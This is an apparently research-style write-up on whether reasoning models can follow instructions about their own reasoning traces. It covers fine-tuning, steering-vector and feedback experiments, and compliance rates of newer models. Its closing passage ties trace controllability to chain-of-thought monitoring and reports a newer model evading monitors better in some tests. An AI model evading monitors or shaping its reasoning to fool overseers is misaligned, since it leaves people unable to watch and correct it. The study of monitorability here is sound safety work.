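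Testing models on instructions that differ from those in training gives better evidence about whether they already had the ability. Nishimura-Gasparian ran such a test for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on two GPT-OSS and two Qwen3 models. After training on 240 examples with the types of instruction used in *ReasonIF*, the models' average compliance with a separate set of instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. Both sets include an instruction to write in capitals, but leaving it out reduces the gain only from 5.9 to 5.0 percentage points.

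Nishimura-Gasparian argues that such a small amount of training probably drew on a latent ability and didn't teach a new one. Improvement on other instructions supports this. The examples included nothing about avoiding a named word, yet compliance with that instruction was among those that improved most. But over 90% of the traces still failed, and one might expect 240 examples to help more if the models lacked only the knowledge that trace instructions matter.

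In individual transcripts, the GPT-OSS models sometimes start to comply with an instruction and then fail to keep it up, which is a different problem from Qwen's and Olmo's fixed opening. Before fine-tuning, GPT-OSS-120B noted in its trace that it should reason in French but did not. On an instruction to use only lower case, it slipped once. GPT-OSS-20B avoided the word "overlap" until the very end of a trace. Told to alternate capital and small letters, it began correctly and drifted back to normal writing, both before and after fine-tuning.

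One transcript shows why an outcome reward might discourage compliance. GPT-OSS-120B was told to put the word "meow" between all other words. Before fine-tuning, it considered doing so but never started. After fine-tuning, it complied, but its trace contained no coherent reasoning. A model that complied like this would seldom solve a hard problem, so rewarding only correct answers would reduce compliance.

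Across all the tasks, fine-tuning had mixed effects on accuracy, but complying could still lower accuracy substantially. If complying lowered accuracy by 25 points, a six-point rise in compliance would reduce average accuracy by only 1.5 points, which the other effects of fine-tuning could easily mask.

Compliance also fell when Nishimura-Gasparian set the GPT-OSS models to a higher reasoning effort, which makes them think for longer. Each model's parameters are the same at every setting, so differences in training can't explain the drop. The most likely cause is the longer traces.

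Kwon and colleagues also tried something simpler: they told a model that its trace had broken the instruction and asked it to answer again. Average compliance rose by about 17 points, counting a prompt as a success if either attempt complied. A second attempt without feedback would also raise compliance by chance, but by at most about 13 points from the 15.6% average, and by less if models always follow some instructions and never follow others. The feedback therefore probably helped. But the second traces were often shorter, and compliance with word limits improved most, so some of the gain may come from writing less.

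### A single vector

Redwood Research tested whether an even smaller change, a steering vector, could match fine-tuning. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it generates text. Redwood trained one on METR's examples, leaving the rest of GPT-OSS-20B unchanged, and added it to one layer at every token. Compliance with format instructions absent from the training examples rose from 1.6% to 14.3%, compared with 13.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

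In both cases, most of the improvement came from a few kinds of instruction. The vector didn't cause unwanted bullet points or capitals when the prompt had no format instruction, but it made outputs wordier and more often degenerate.

The experiment tested how the vector worked by copying parts of a run with the vector into a run without it. Copying only the attention patterns from six late layers recovered over 70% of the gain. With the vector, the model attended more to the words naming the required format and hardly any more to the rest of the instruction. Redwood Research concludes that the low scores may reflect a failure to bring out an existing ability, since one vector seems too simple to install a new skill.

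An automated research system designed and ran these experiments. People supplied the idea, checked the design and write-up, and spot-checked that the final code reproduced the results, but they didn't review the code in detail. They judged the work to be as rigorous as a typical project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, or slightly less. One reader asked whether they had chosen this result from several attempts, and another asked whether the effect would hold with differently worded prompts. A failed variant strengthens the concern about wording. It used a vector made by subtracting the average activations of non-complying traces from those of complying ones. The vector helped somewhat with the kinds of instruction used to make it, but compliance with new kinds was 0%.

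Another reader objected that the conclusion was too strong, arguing that reinforcement learning makes low-rank changes to a model, which are changes along relatively few directions. The training that lowered compliance could have been a small change that another small change might reverse. The objection also applies to the 240 training examples, because a small fix shows that the obstacle is small but not where it came from.

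If the outcome-reward explanation is right, compliance should be recoverable. In the two-option model, training makes complying traces less likely without making the model worse at writing them. So evidence that models still have the ability counts against the idea that reinforcement learning destroyed it, but not against the idea that reinforcement learning made models stop using it. To test whether a habit formed earlier is responsible instead, researchers could bar "Okay" in Olmo's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. If this improved compliance equally in both, the obstacle would predate the reward.

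### Newer models

The compliance rates that Nishimura-Gasparian cites for OpenAI's models rise from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. They should have fallen if each round of outcome-only training reduced compliance further.

Open models show no steady decline either. The table gives Van Deventer and colleagues' scores for successive Qwen and DeepSeek models. It averages the scores for the six instructions to add something or change the style.

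| Model | Additions and style | Avoid a certain word | No first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

In the Qwen models, scores for additions and style rose while those for prohibitions fell. DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the opposite pattern. Across all twelve models, scores on the two groups of instructions had a slightly negative average correlation of −0.29. If the models had become less obedient in the trace generally, both scores should have fallen together. Correlations across only twelve models are noisy, but the rise in Qwen's scores for additions and style is far too large to be noise.

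Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports OpenAI's latest compliance figures as 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. OpenAI confirms that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on trace controllability. The earlier figures for GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 didn't have the same length restriction, so they aren't directly comparable, and the 1.7% isn't evidence of a collapse after GPT-5.2. Because the new figures all come from traces within the same length range, differences in trace length can't explain much of the rise to 60.9%.

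A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests, according to a summary quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This doesn't show whether compliance rose again, because evading a monitor isn't the same as following an instruction about its reasoning.

The rise is hard to reconcile with steady erosion, unless newer models had less reinforcement learning than older ones, which seems unlikely. It is easier to reconcile with reward indifference, because OpenAI's training may have rewarded trace compliance. Financial Express reports that OpenAI considers high controllability undesirable, so the company presumably didn't reward it on purpose. But it has accidentally graded reasoning traces during reinforcement learning, an episode that Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*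 examines. If that happened to Astra or its predecessors, some of their compliance may have been rewarded. Otherwise, something other than direct reward can raise trace compliance by more than forty points between two models.
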